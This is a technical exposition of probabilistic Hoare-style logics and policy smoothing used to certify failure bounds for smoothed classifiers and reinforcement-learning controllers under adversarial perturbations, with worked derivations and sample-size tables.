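| Sequence | c₁ leads from Pre to Mid with index β₁, and c₂ leads from Mid to Post with index β₂ | β₁ + β₂ |
| Branch | Both branches lead to Post with the same index β | β |
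| Loop | The body preserves a condition Inv with index β, and the loop runs at most k times | kβ |
| Conjunction | The same program reaches Post₁ with index β₁ and Post₂ with index β₂ | β₁ + β₂, for both together |
| Weakening | Any judgement with index β | Any larger number |
| Frame | A judgement with index β, and a condition on variables that the program does not change | β, with that condition added before and after |

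Weakening also lets the prover strengthen Pre or relax Post. Another rule covers calls to external code, such as an attacker or the road. This rule has index 0, but the prover learns only the type of the returned value.

The sampling rule needs an axiom for every random instruction. Barthe and colleagues supply one for Laplace noise, and Propositions 1 and 2 supply the ones for smoothing:

⊢_α_p  y ← PREDICT(x) : true ⇒ y = abstain, or y = g(x)

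⊢_α_c  (c, R) ← CERTIFY(x₀) : true ⇒ c = abstain, or g(x′) = c whenever ‖x′ − x₀‖ < R

The precondition "true" covers every possible state of the computer's memory. If the seed of a pseudo-random generator is an ordinary program variable, some of those states contain a bad seed, so the axiom is false. The proof therefore has to treat the random bits as truly random and keep the generator's quality, ε_gen, as a separate assumption.

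aHL covers only discrete distributions, but it can treat PREDICT and CERTIFY as single instructions even when they use Gaussian noise, provided their inputs are machine numbers. PREDICT returns one of finitely many classes or an abstention, and CERTIFY's radius depends only on a count of votes, so each routine has finitely many possible outputs and therefore a discrete output distribution. The noise itself has to be discrete only if the prover wants to verify a routine's code line by line. The coin-flip procedure of Voráček and Hein provides such noise.

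Another way to handle the noise is to verify a sampler that produces real numbers exactly. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Gaussian and Laplace distributions. Its programs draw only random whole numbers and produce the digits of a sample on request, to any precision. A proof assistant checked the results, apart from two standard facts about integrals that the paper takes as axioms. The paper also derives a continuous version of the Laplace bound that Barthe and colleagues had to assume. It does not prove that the samplers terminate, although a proof on paper exists. A network that computes with finite precision would round these exact samples anyway, so the coin-flip procedure is probably easier to verify for smoothing.

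### Deriving the bound for a controller

Take the following controller, which makes k decisions:

```
repeat k times:
    (z, x) ← World(u)
    y ← PREDICT(x)
    if y is a class:  u ← Act(y)
    else:             u ← Fallback(x)
```

World is external code. It receives the last action u and returns the clean input z and the received input x, which an attacker may have disturbed. The controller never reads z, which is there only so that the conditions can mention it. Three conditions matter:

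- Right(z): g returns the true label of z at every input within distance r of z.
- Near(z, x): x lies within distance r of z.
- Safe(z, u): the action u is safe when the clean input is z.

Suppose that acting on the true label is always safe, and that the fallback fails with probability at most φ from any state. Let Inv be the condition "at every completed step, if Right and Near held, the action was safe". The derivation then runs as follows:

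1. ⊢_0 (z, x) ← World(u) : Inv ⇒ Inv. This is the external call rule with the frame rule, since World cannot change the record of earlier steps.
2. ⊢_α_p y ← PREDICT(x) : Inv ⇒ Inv, and y = abstain or y = g(x). This is the PREDICT axiom with the frame rule.
3. ⊢_0 u ← Act(y) : y = g(x) ⇒ if Right(z) and Near(z, x), then Safe(z, u). If both conditions hold, g(x) is the true label of z, and acting on it is safe.
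4. ⊢_φ u ← Fallback(x) : true ⇒ Safe(z, u). This is an assumption about the fallback.
5. Weaken line 3 from index 0 to φ and apply the branch rule to lines 3 and 4. The whole if-statement has index φ.
6. Apply the sequence rule to lines 1, 2 and 5. The loop body preserves Inv with index α_p + φ.
7. Apply the loop rule. After k steps, Inv holds except with probability at most k(α_p + φ).

Line 7 does not yet establish that the car acted safely, because Inv promises nothing at a step where g was wrong or the disturbance too large. Two assumptions about the world complete the argument:

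8. Right(z) holds at every step, except with probability at most k·e_label.
9. Near(z, x) holds at every step, except with probability at most k·e_norm.
10. Apply the conjunction rule to lines 7, 8 and 9, then weakening. Every action is safe, except with probability at most

k(α_p + φ + e_label + e_norm).

Lines 8 and 9 need evidence from outside the program. The logic cannot derive them, because its external call rule gives no information about the values that World returns. For line 8, the clean inputs at different steps need not be independent, because the union bound only adds the probabilities of a mistake at each step. That sum is k times the average probability over the steps, so the test set has to represent the steps that occur in operation when this same controller drives the car.

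For a system with a stored reference, the program runs CERTIFY once before the loop. No instruction in the loop changes x₀, c or R, so the frame rule preserves the certificate through every iteration. The sequence rule adds α_c once, while the loop rule multiplies α_p by k. If a person has checked the reference's label, the certificate also replaces line 8.

A designer can check such a derivation with an ordinary verifier, because Barthe and colleagues show how to turn it into a proof in ordinary Hoare logic. They replace every random instruction with a non-random procedure that may return any value satisfying the instruction's postcondition, and they add the instruction's index to a counter. If the verifier proves that the program ends in Post with the counter at most β, the original judgement follows.

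### Inputs chosen after seeing earlier answers

The car's actions change what the camera sees next, and an attacker may study each answer before preparing the next input. Neither affects the derivation. Let h be one possible history of the run up to the moment when World delivers x. PREDICT then draws fresh noise, so given h it returns a wrong class with probability at most α_p. Averaging over all histories gives

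P(wrong class at step t) = Σ P(h) · P(wrong class at step t, given h) ≤ α_p,

where the sum runs over every h. The union bound then adds up the steps. Since nothing in this argument multiplies the probabilities of different steps, the calls can depend on each other in any way.

Barthe and colleagues verify an algorithm with the same structure, Sparse Vector, which protects the privacy of a database while reporting whether each of Q queries exceeds a threshold. The person asking may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The algorithm adds noise to the threshold once and fresh noise to every query's value. The proof assigns an index of β/(Q + 1) to the threshold and the same to each of the Q steps, for a total of β. The noisy threshold corresponds to a stored certificate, and the queries correspond to calls to PREDICT. Adding queries also has little effect in both cases, because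 the algorithm's error margin grows with the logarithm of (Q + 1)/β, much as PREDICT's minimum number of votes grows with the logarithm of 1/α_p.

aHL expresses that the noise is secret by giving external code its own memory and no access to the program's variables. External code also cannot call the program's procedures, so the proof needs a stronger rule if the attacker can call the car's own PREDICT between decisions. *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2018) provides one in a logic called Ellora. Under that rule, the attacker's code preserves a condition if every procedure it may call preserves it, subject to restrictions on the condition.

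PREDICT's guarantee still holds if the program draws secret noise in advance, but line 2 assumes that the input is fixed when the program draws the noise. *Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a guessing game. An adversary names a number, and the program then draws a secret number from N + 1 possibilities. The two match with probability at most 1/(N + 1), and the proof is easy because the guess is already known when the program draws. If the program draws first and the adversary guesses without seeing the result, the same bound holds, but the earlier proof fails because there is no guess to avoid at the time of the draw.

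Elton, a logic for programs that run unknown code, handles this by postponing the draw inside the proof until something depends on its value. Li and colleagues prove that the postponement does not change what the program computes. In another of their examples, an adversary may replace a hidden random bit with a fresh one or invert it, as often as it likes, and the final bit is still fair. The bit must stay hidden because an adversary that could read it could force either value.

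### What the branch rule loses

Line 5 charges φ at every step, even when PREDICT returns a class and the fallback never runs. Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi (2018), in *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability*, give a small example of the same loss. A program flips a fair coin. On heads it fails with probability p, and on tails with probability p/2. Its true failure probability is

½ · p + ½ · p/2 = 0.75p.

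Adding the two paths as separate failures would give 1.5p, but the branch rule takes the larger of the two and gives p. Smith and colleagues accept this loss because it keeps the arithmetic simple enough to automate. Their tool chooses an axiom for each random instruction and finds the intermediate conditions by itself.

Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024), in *Error Credits*, recover the exact figure in a logic called Eris. Instead of attaching one number to a judgement, Eris treats the permitted failure probability as a budget that the proof holds and spends. Holding ε credits allows the proof to ignore an event of probability ε. Credits can be split and added, and a full credit of 1 proves anything, since every failure probability is at most 1. When the program draws a number n uniformly from 0 to N, the proof may assign a different budget E(n) to each outcome, as long as the average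 stays the same:

(E(0) + E(1) + … + E(N))/(N + 1) = ε.

In the coin example, heads needs p credits and tails needs p/2, so 0.75p is enough at the start.

For the controller, a wrong class needs a full credit, an abstention needs φ credits to pay for the fallback, and a correct class needs none. If PREDICT returns a wrong class with probability w and abstains with probability q, one step needs only

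w + qφ.

For the worked certificate, with 100 votes, α_p = 0.001 and an input no more than 0.74 from the reference, PREDICT abstains with probability at most 0.0007, and w is below 10⁻²⁰. If φ is 0.001, Eris gives a bound of 7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. In aHL, the designer can either add the fallback's full failure probability, which gives a bound of at least 0.001, or count every abstention as a failure, which gives 0.0007. Both are about a thousand times larger than the Eris bound.

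An attacker who can force abstentions removes this advantage, because q can then be 1 and the Eris bound is w + φ, which is no better than line 6. The multiplication also requires the fallback to fail with probability at most φ after every abstention, a condition that the earlier fog example violates.

Unlike an index in aHL, credits can also depend on values that the program computes. Suppose a camera frame may contain up to 20 signs, and each sign needs its own call to PREDICT. If each loop iteration handles one frame, aHL adds 20α_p to the index for every frame, even an empty one. An Eris proof can use 3α_p in credits for a frame with three signs and none for a frame without signs. A designer could limit the car to 36,000 calls, count them as they happen, and switch to the fallback when the car reaches the limit.

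Ellora reaches the same precision with conditions that describe the whole distribution of program states, rather than one state at a time. At a branch, it splits the distribution according to the test, follows both parts and adds the results, so each path is weighted by its probability. Ellora can also express independence. Any aHL proof carries over to it, because the judgement ⊢_β c : Pre ⇒ Post becomes the statement that the probability of violating Post is at most β. Reasoning about loops is more complicated in Ellora, although it allows an upper bound on a failure probability as a condition in any loop. Ellora, too, uses discrete distributions, but its designers see no obstacle to extending it to continuous ones.

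In aHL and the basic version of Eris, a program that never finishes satisfies every judgement because it never ends in a bad state, so a car controller that hangs at a junction would pass. Aguirre and colleagues also define a version of Eris that counts never finishing as a failure, but even then, a proof that the car brakes in time needs a separate bound on the running time.

In continuing work on these logics, *First Steps Towards Probabilistic Iris* (2026) aims to combine independence and conditioning with programs that allocate memory as they run. A smoothing proof might benefit more from a logic that checks the statistical test inside PREDICT. The PREDICT axiom assumes that the test's requirements are met, for example that the votes are independent and that their number was fixed in advance. *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs*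 (2022) presents a logic, apparently the first of its kind according to the paper, for checking that a program meets the requirements of the tests it uses. *StatWhy* (2024) implements this logic as a verifier for OCaml programs. But the logic is used to prove that a test justifies a statistical belief, so a designer would probably have to translate its conclusions into failure indices before using them in line 2.

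### One hour of decisions

Suppose the target is that all 36,000 decisions in an hour are safe, except with probability at most 0.001. With the conventional α_p = 0.001, sampling error alone contributes

36,000 × 0.001 = 36.

This bound is uninformative, although the car may still be quite safe.

Give half the target, 0.0005, to sampling error. Each call may then use

α_p = 0.0005/36,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

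By the formula for PREDICT, this takes at least 28 unanimous votes. Votes are not always unanimous, so the program should draw more. At ten decisions a second, it has 0.1 seconds for each, enough for about 80 votes at the speed of the ImageNet network on the A100. The leading class then needs at least 66 of the 80 votes. If each vote at some input has an 80 percent chance of going to g's class, PREDICT will abstain there more often than not. Making the sampling term small therefore makes the program rely on the fallback more often.

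Give the other half to g's mistakes. Each decision may then have e_label ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, and the test-set formula from the label premise requires

ln(1/0.001)/(1.4 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 5 × 10⁸

independent labelled inputs, with no errors, for 99.9 percent confidence. At ten frames a second, that is as many frames as a car records in 13,800 hours. Collecting independent inputs would take far more driving.

Computing time also depends on whether the inputs can be disturbed. If nothing disturbs them, so that r = 0, PREDICT with 28 votes could process all half a billion test images in about 200 days on one A100. If Right(z) has to cover a ball around each input, every test image needs a certificate, which would take nearly 2,000 years on the same processor with 100,000 votes per image. Fewer votes suffice for a small radius, but someone still has to label all the images.

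At this point the two halves have used up the entire target, and three terms remain:

| Term | Bound for the hour | What supports it | Cost of a bound ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 36,000 α_p = 0.0005 | 28 unanimous votes per call | 3 more votes per call |
| g's mistakes | 36,000 e_label = 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁸ labelled inputs without an error | 5 × 10⁹ labelled inputs |
| Chance that the test misled | 0.001, once | The same test | A third more labelled inputs |
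| Excessive disturbance | 36,000 e_norm | Knowledge of the sensor and of possible attacks | No general method |
| Fallback | 36,000 φ | A separate safety argument | Depends on the fallback |

The chance that the test gave a misleading result is as large as the whole target. A designer can report this chance separately, by stating that, with 99.9 percent confidence, an hour of driving meets the target, or include it in the budget, which requires a larger test. For example, allowing 0.00005 for a misleading test result and 0.00045 for g's mistakes raises the number of labelled inputs to about 8 × 10⁸.

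If an attacker can force an abstention at every step, φ must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ to keep the fallback's share of the hourly bound at 0.0001. Establishing that limit by testing alone would take even more trials than testing g. Engineers have a better chance of establishing it for a simple mechanism they can analyse directly, such as a brake. If PREDICT abstains on at most 1 percent of calls whatever the history, an Eris proof allows φ to be a hundred times larger.

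Against a deliberate attacker on a public road, the disturbance term can be the largest, since nothing prevents a change longer than r. Without an attacker, the largest term is e_label, which covers g's mistakes. A test of 10,000 inputs without an error gives e_label ≤ 0.0007, which is just low enough for a single decision. Summed over an hour of decisions, the bound is about 25, or 50,000 times the sampling term.

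The sum may also be far too pessimistic. If a sign stays in view for 30 frames and g mislabels either all of them or none, the union bound counts one mistake 30 times. The logic cannot account for this correlation because it bounds each step separately.

### The line that fails when the program runs f

Suppose a developer saves time by replacing "y ← PREDICT(x)" with "y ← f(x)". The base network now runs once on the received input, without noise. Nothing else changes, and the test results for g and any stored certificates are still true.

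The derivation fails at line 2. The rule for ordinary assignments gives

⊢_0 y ← f(x) : Inv ⇒ Inv, and y = f(x),

but line 3 needs y = g(x). Because f and g can disagree at the received input, the smallest index that the certificates allow for that condition is 1, and the loop rule turns it into 36,000.

The developer might try to avoid this by rewriting all the conditions in terms of f. Right(z) would then mean that f returns the true label at every input within distance r of z. Lines 1 to 7 still hold, with an index of 0 at line 2, but the proof fails at line 8 because the certificates for the test inputs give no evidence about f. If r = 0, the developer can test f directly on clean inputs and complete the proof, which then doesn't use smoothing.

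## Certifying a whole run instead of each decision

A sum over 36,000 decisions counts every possible mistake, including harmless ones, such as when a car misreads a distant sign in one frame and reads it correctly in the next. A run, which the literature calls an episode, is one use of the system from start to finish, such as an hour of driving. A designer can avoid the sum by treating "the whole run is safe" as one event, measuring how often it happens without an attacker, and proving a limit on how far an attacker can lower that probability.

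Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards which actions to choose. The network, called a policy and written π, takes an observation, such as a camera image, and returns an action.

### One noise draw per observation

The deployed program is short:

```
repeat until the run ends:
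    receive the observation o      (an attacker may have changed it)
    draw ε from the Gaussian with standard deviation σ
    carry out the action π(o + ε)
```

It uses the single noisy vote described earlier at every step. It takes no majority vote and never has to abstain, so each decision needs only one run of the network.

An attacker adds a perturbation δ_t to the t-th observation, within a budget B for the whole run:

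√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

The attacker may choose δ_t based on everything that has happened so far, including the noise from earlier steps, and may save the budget for important moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in the video game Pong. But the attacker must choose δ_t before the program draws the noise for step t.

Let p be the probability that a run of this noisy program is safe when nobody attacks it. Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues then gives

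P(safe run under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the shifted-probability bound with the total budget B in place of the length of one change. The number of steps does not appear in it. "Safe" can mean any property that can be determined from a full record of the run, such as "no collision" or "the total reward exceeded 100".

Every part of the program that uses the observation must use the noisy copy. If an emergency brake uses the raw image, the theorem no longer applies, because an attacker can influence the brake through an input that has no noise. Each frame must also keep the same noise whenever it is reused. Most of the agents in the paper take the last four or five frames as input, so the program adds noise to each frame once, when it arrives, and stores the noisy version. If the program drew fresh noise at every use, a perturbation of one frame would count against B each time the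 frame was used.

The noise makes the policy worse at its task, so designers may want to leave it out. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing the policies at σ = 0.10 lowered their success rate without attacks to about 65 percent. The paper therefore deploys the policy without smoothing and uses the certificate only as a check on training. This use is reasonable, but the certificate cannot then be a premise about the deployed program.

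### Why an adaptive attacker gains nothing

The theorem for a single input does not cover an attacker who reacts to the agent's actions. Suppose each observation is one number, and the agent's first action reveals whether the first noisy value was high or low. The attacker then raises the second observation in one case and lowers it in the other. The pairs of noisy values would otherwise form a round Gaussian cloud, but the attack moves half of the cloud up and half down, so the result is not the shifted copy of the original that the theorem assumes.

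Kumar and colleagues replace this attacker with simpler ones that are at least as harmful in the worst case. An attacker who randomizes does no better than one who always makes the most damaging of the possible random choices. The proof then works backwards from the end of the run. Given the history, the remaining noise is an isotropic Gaussian, and the worst case depends only on the length of the remaining perturbation, not on its direction or how it is divided between steps. The attacker might therefore as well use the rest of the budget at once. Repeating this argument back to the start leaves an attacker who adds B to one number in the first observation and then does nothing, which is a case the original theorem covers.

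*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* gives a shorter argument for a related setting. Applied here, it writes X_t for the noise at step t divided by σ, and u_t for δ_t/σ. The probability density of a run with the attack, divided by its density without the attack, is

exp(M − ½Σ‖u_t‖²), where M = Σ u_tᵀX_t.

The proof adds an imaginary last step in which the attacker uses up any remaining budget, so Σ‖u_t‖² is exactly B²/σ². The attacker fixes u_t before the program draws X_t, so given the history, each term u_tᵀX_t is normal with mean 0 and variance ‖u_t‖². These variances add up to B²/σ² along every history, so M is normal with that variance whatever the attacker's strategy, just as if the attacker had shifted a single Gaussian by B. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then gives the same bound as before.

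Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which an attack lowers the probability exactly to the bound, so no formula can give a better bound without more information about the system.

### How many test runs a bound needs

The designer runs the noisy policy n times without an attacker, counts the safe runs, and computes a lower confidence bound p_L on p with the Clopper–Pearson method. This bound is too high with probability at most α_c, which enters the proof once, in the verification stage. The deployed program estimates nothing, so it adds no sampling error of its own. The failure index for one run is

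1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_L) − B/σ).

If all of 10,000 test runs are safe, then with 99.9 percent confidence a run without an attack fails with probability at most 0.07 percent. At B = σ the bound rises to 1.4 percent, at 2σ to 11.5 percent and at 3σ to 42 percent. The following table gives the number of runs needed for other targets, assuming that every run is safe:

| Failure bound for one run | No attack | B = σ/2 | B = σ |
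|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 690 | 2,900 | 15,700 |
| 0.1 percent | 6,900 | 42,000 | 320,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 million | 93 million | 1.6 billion |

Kumar and colleagues simulated one round of Pong in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, 1.6 billion rounds would take about 20 years on one graphics card.

The minimum number of votes that PREDICT needs grows only with log(1/α_p). The number of test runs grows much faster, in proportion to 1 over the failure bound without an attack and more steeply with one.

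But a proof based on voting also has to bound g's mistakes. In the earlier example of an hour's driving with a failure target of 0.001, that took 500 million labelled inputs. Without an attacker, 6,900 safe one-hour runs support the same target. Those runs contain about 250 million decisions, but nobody has to label the decisions, and only the runs have to be independent. If the car misreads a sign for 30 frames, that counts as at most one failed run.

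Voting has a large advantage against an attacker who disturbs every frame. An attacker who spreads a total budget of B = σ = 0.5 evenly over 36,000 frames changes each frame by only 0.0026, which is less than changing one colour value by one brightness level (0.0039). A proof based on voting with r = 0.5 allows a perturbation of length 0.5 in every frame. This amounts to a total budget of 190σ, at which policy smoothing guarantees practically nothing.

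Voting is therefore the better premise when an attacker can disturb many inputs or when the sampling term has to be tiny. It also suits systems in which parts other than the network change often, since its certificates concern only the network. A whole-run premise suits short runs, small total disturbances and failure targets of perhaps one in a thousand. It is especially useful when single mistakes are usually harmless or the right action at each step is unknown. But any change to the policy, the brakes or the environment can change p, so the designer has to repeat the test runs.

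### Certified rewards in games

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four standard tasks, with 10,000 runs for each certificate and 95 percent confidence:

| Task | Observation | Length of a run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 4 numbers | up to 200 steps | 0.1–0.2 |
| Pong, one round | 84 × 84 grey image | about 100 steps | 0.4–0.5 |
| Freeway | 84 × 84 grey image | 250 steps | 1.4 |
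| Mountain Car | position and velocity | up to 999 steps | 0.7–0.9 |

On Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's certified mean reward under any attack within the budget was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under one practical attack. The smoothed agents also resisted attack much better than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were pessimistic or the attack was weak.

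The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player scores 21 goals. The bound has to allow for a system in which one perturbation ruins everything after it, but a perturbation in one round of Pong barely affects the next. To do the same average damage, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise that the agent can tolerate stays the same. Certifying the rounds separately would help only if each bound held from any state in which an attacked round could end.

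In Pong and Mountain Car the reward is 0 or 1, so a certified mean is also a certified probability of success. For other rewards, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem at many thresholds. If the observed rewards are r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_m, all nonnegative, and P_i is a lower bound on the probability of earning at least r_i, then the mean under attack is at least

Σ (r_i − r_{i−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_i) − B/σ), with r₀ = 0.

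All the P_i have to hold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality ensures this by subtracting the same margin, √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), from every observed share. That margin is too large for a safety claim. With 10,000 perfect runs and 99.9 percent confidence, it gives a failure bound of 14 percent at B = σ, ten times the Clopper–Pearson figure. A safety proof should instead bound a single event, chosen before the runs begin.

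A certified mean reward is also weak evidence of safety by itself. If the highest possible reward is 200, 5 percent of runs could have zero reward and the mean could still be 190.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the mean reward without thresholds. It uses convex optimisation to find the lowest mean reward among all distributions over runs within a fixed divergence of the attack-free one. It uses 1,000 runs to choose the optimisation's settings and 10,000 fresh runs to compute the bound, much as CERTIFY uses two batches of votes. The method also covers ℓ1 budgets and attackers who change a limited number of the agent's actions.

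Mu and colleagues report higher certified rewards than policy smoothing on Cartpole and Freeway. If both certificates are valid, the gain must come from how the methods handle limited samples. With the exact reward distribution, the threshold method is optimal for Euclidean attacks, because a one-step game whose reward falls as the first noise value rises meets the bound at every threshold at once. The ℓ1 formula from Mu and colleagues also contains the lowest reward of any run. A proof has to use the lowest possible reward there instead of the lowest sampled reward, since a sample may miss the worst run.

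Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this method to a score that penalises variable rewards:

U = (1/b) ln E[exp(bR)], with b < 0,

where R is the total reward. For small b, this is roughly the mean plus b/2 times the variance. A lower bound on U does limit bad runs, because by Markov's inequality a run earns c or less with probability at most exp(−|b|(U − c)). In their experiments, training with more aversion to risk first raised the certified scores and then lowered them, as the policies became too cautious.

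The paper and *ReCePS* both simplify by assuming that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The proof works without this assumption for Euclidean and ℓ1 budgets. Kumar and colleagues' theorem holds for every event, so it bounds the relevant divergences just as tightly when the attacker spreads the budget over the run.

Better training can enlarge the certificates. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) notes that certified rewards fall rapidly to zero as the budget grows, and that the noise lowers rewards even without an attack. Its method adds a term to the training objective that favors a larger certified radius at each step, and has the policy imitate a conventionally trained network to keep training stable. The certified mean reward was up to twice that of earlier methods. The theorem and the deployed program stay the same, so the retrained policy needs only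 new test runs.

### Runs that include a fallback

A whole-run bound can cover a fallback without a separate term φ. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* shows this for a controller that adds noise to its proposed actions instead of its observations. At each step, the controller computes a preferred action, draws N noisy proposals around it, and carries out the first one that passes a check. If none passes, it tries a fixed list of fallback actions in order. If those fail too, it records an abstention and stops.

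The record of the run includes every fallback and abstention, so the designer decides in advance which of them count as failures. If the event is "no collision and no abstention", each abstention in the test runs lowers p_L. The bound also covers an attacker who tries to force abstentions, since a forced abstention makes the event fail.

The attacker here moves the centre of the proposals by Δ_t at each step. With independent noise, this shifts all N proposals at once, which counts as one shift of length √N‖Δ_t‖. (A vote over 100 noisy copies at every step would make each perturbation count ten times as much for the same reason, if one used this bound.) The controller can reduce the cost by giving the proposals partly the same noise. If their correlation is ρ, the theorem replaces B/σ with any μ that satisfies

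Σ κ‖Δ_t‖²/σ² ≤ μ², where κ = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For four proposals with ρ = 59/63, κ is 1.05 instead of 4. But the proposals are then almost identical, so drawing four helps little.

The researchers tested three trained controllers on a simulated navigation task, each with one proposal and with four. A run counted as safe if the controller incurred no penalty before it reached the goal or 500 steps had passed. Of 256 runs per setting, between 187 and 211 were safe, and using four proposals instead of one changed the count by at most two. After allowing for sampling error in all six settings, the lower bounds on the safe-run probability were 0.60 to 0.69. With a total shift of up to 0.02, they fell to between 0.56 and 0.66.

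These figures are far too low for a safety case. Most of the safe runs timed out, and only 59 to 107 runs in each setting reached the goal without a penalty. An earlier study by the same researchers had required reaching the goal and failed to certify even a probability of one half. They then used a small pilot to help choose the weaker event and tested it on 256 new starting positions, which kept the confidence level valid.

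The theorem requires the check, the fallback actions and the physics to work the same way with and without the attack. An attacker who alters the camera image may also change the check's input, so this certificate does not cover attacks on observations.

### From the simulator to the road

The bound p_L applies to the environment used for the test runs. The theorem accounts for changed observations, but not for a simulator with the wrong tyre friction or overly predictable pedestrians. An attack magnifies such errors. Suppose 10,000 simulated runs are all safe, but the true probability of a safe run on the road is one percentage point below p_L. Applying the theorem to this lower probability raises the failure bound at B = σ from 1.4 to 9.7 percent.

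The bound is a marginal guarantee because p is an average over starting conditions, so those have to match as well. For example, the 256-run experiment supports a claim only about the average over its 256 starting positions. An attacker who can choose the road or the weather can therefore do damage without using any of B.
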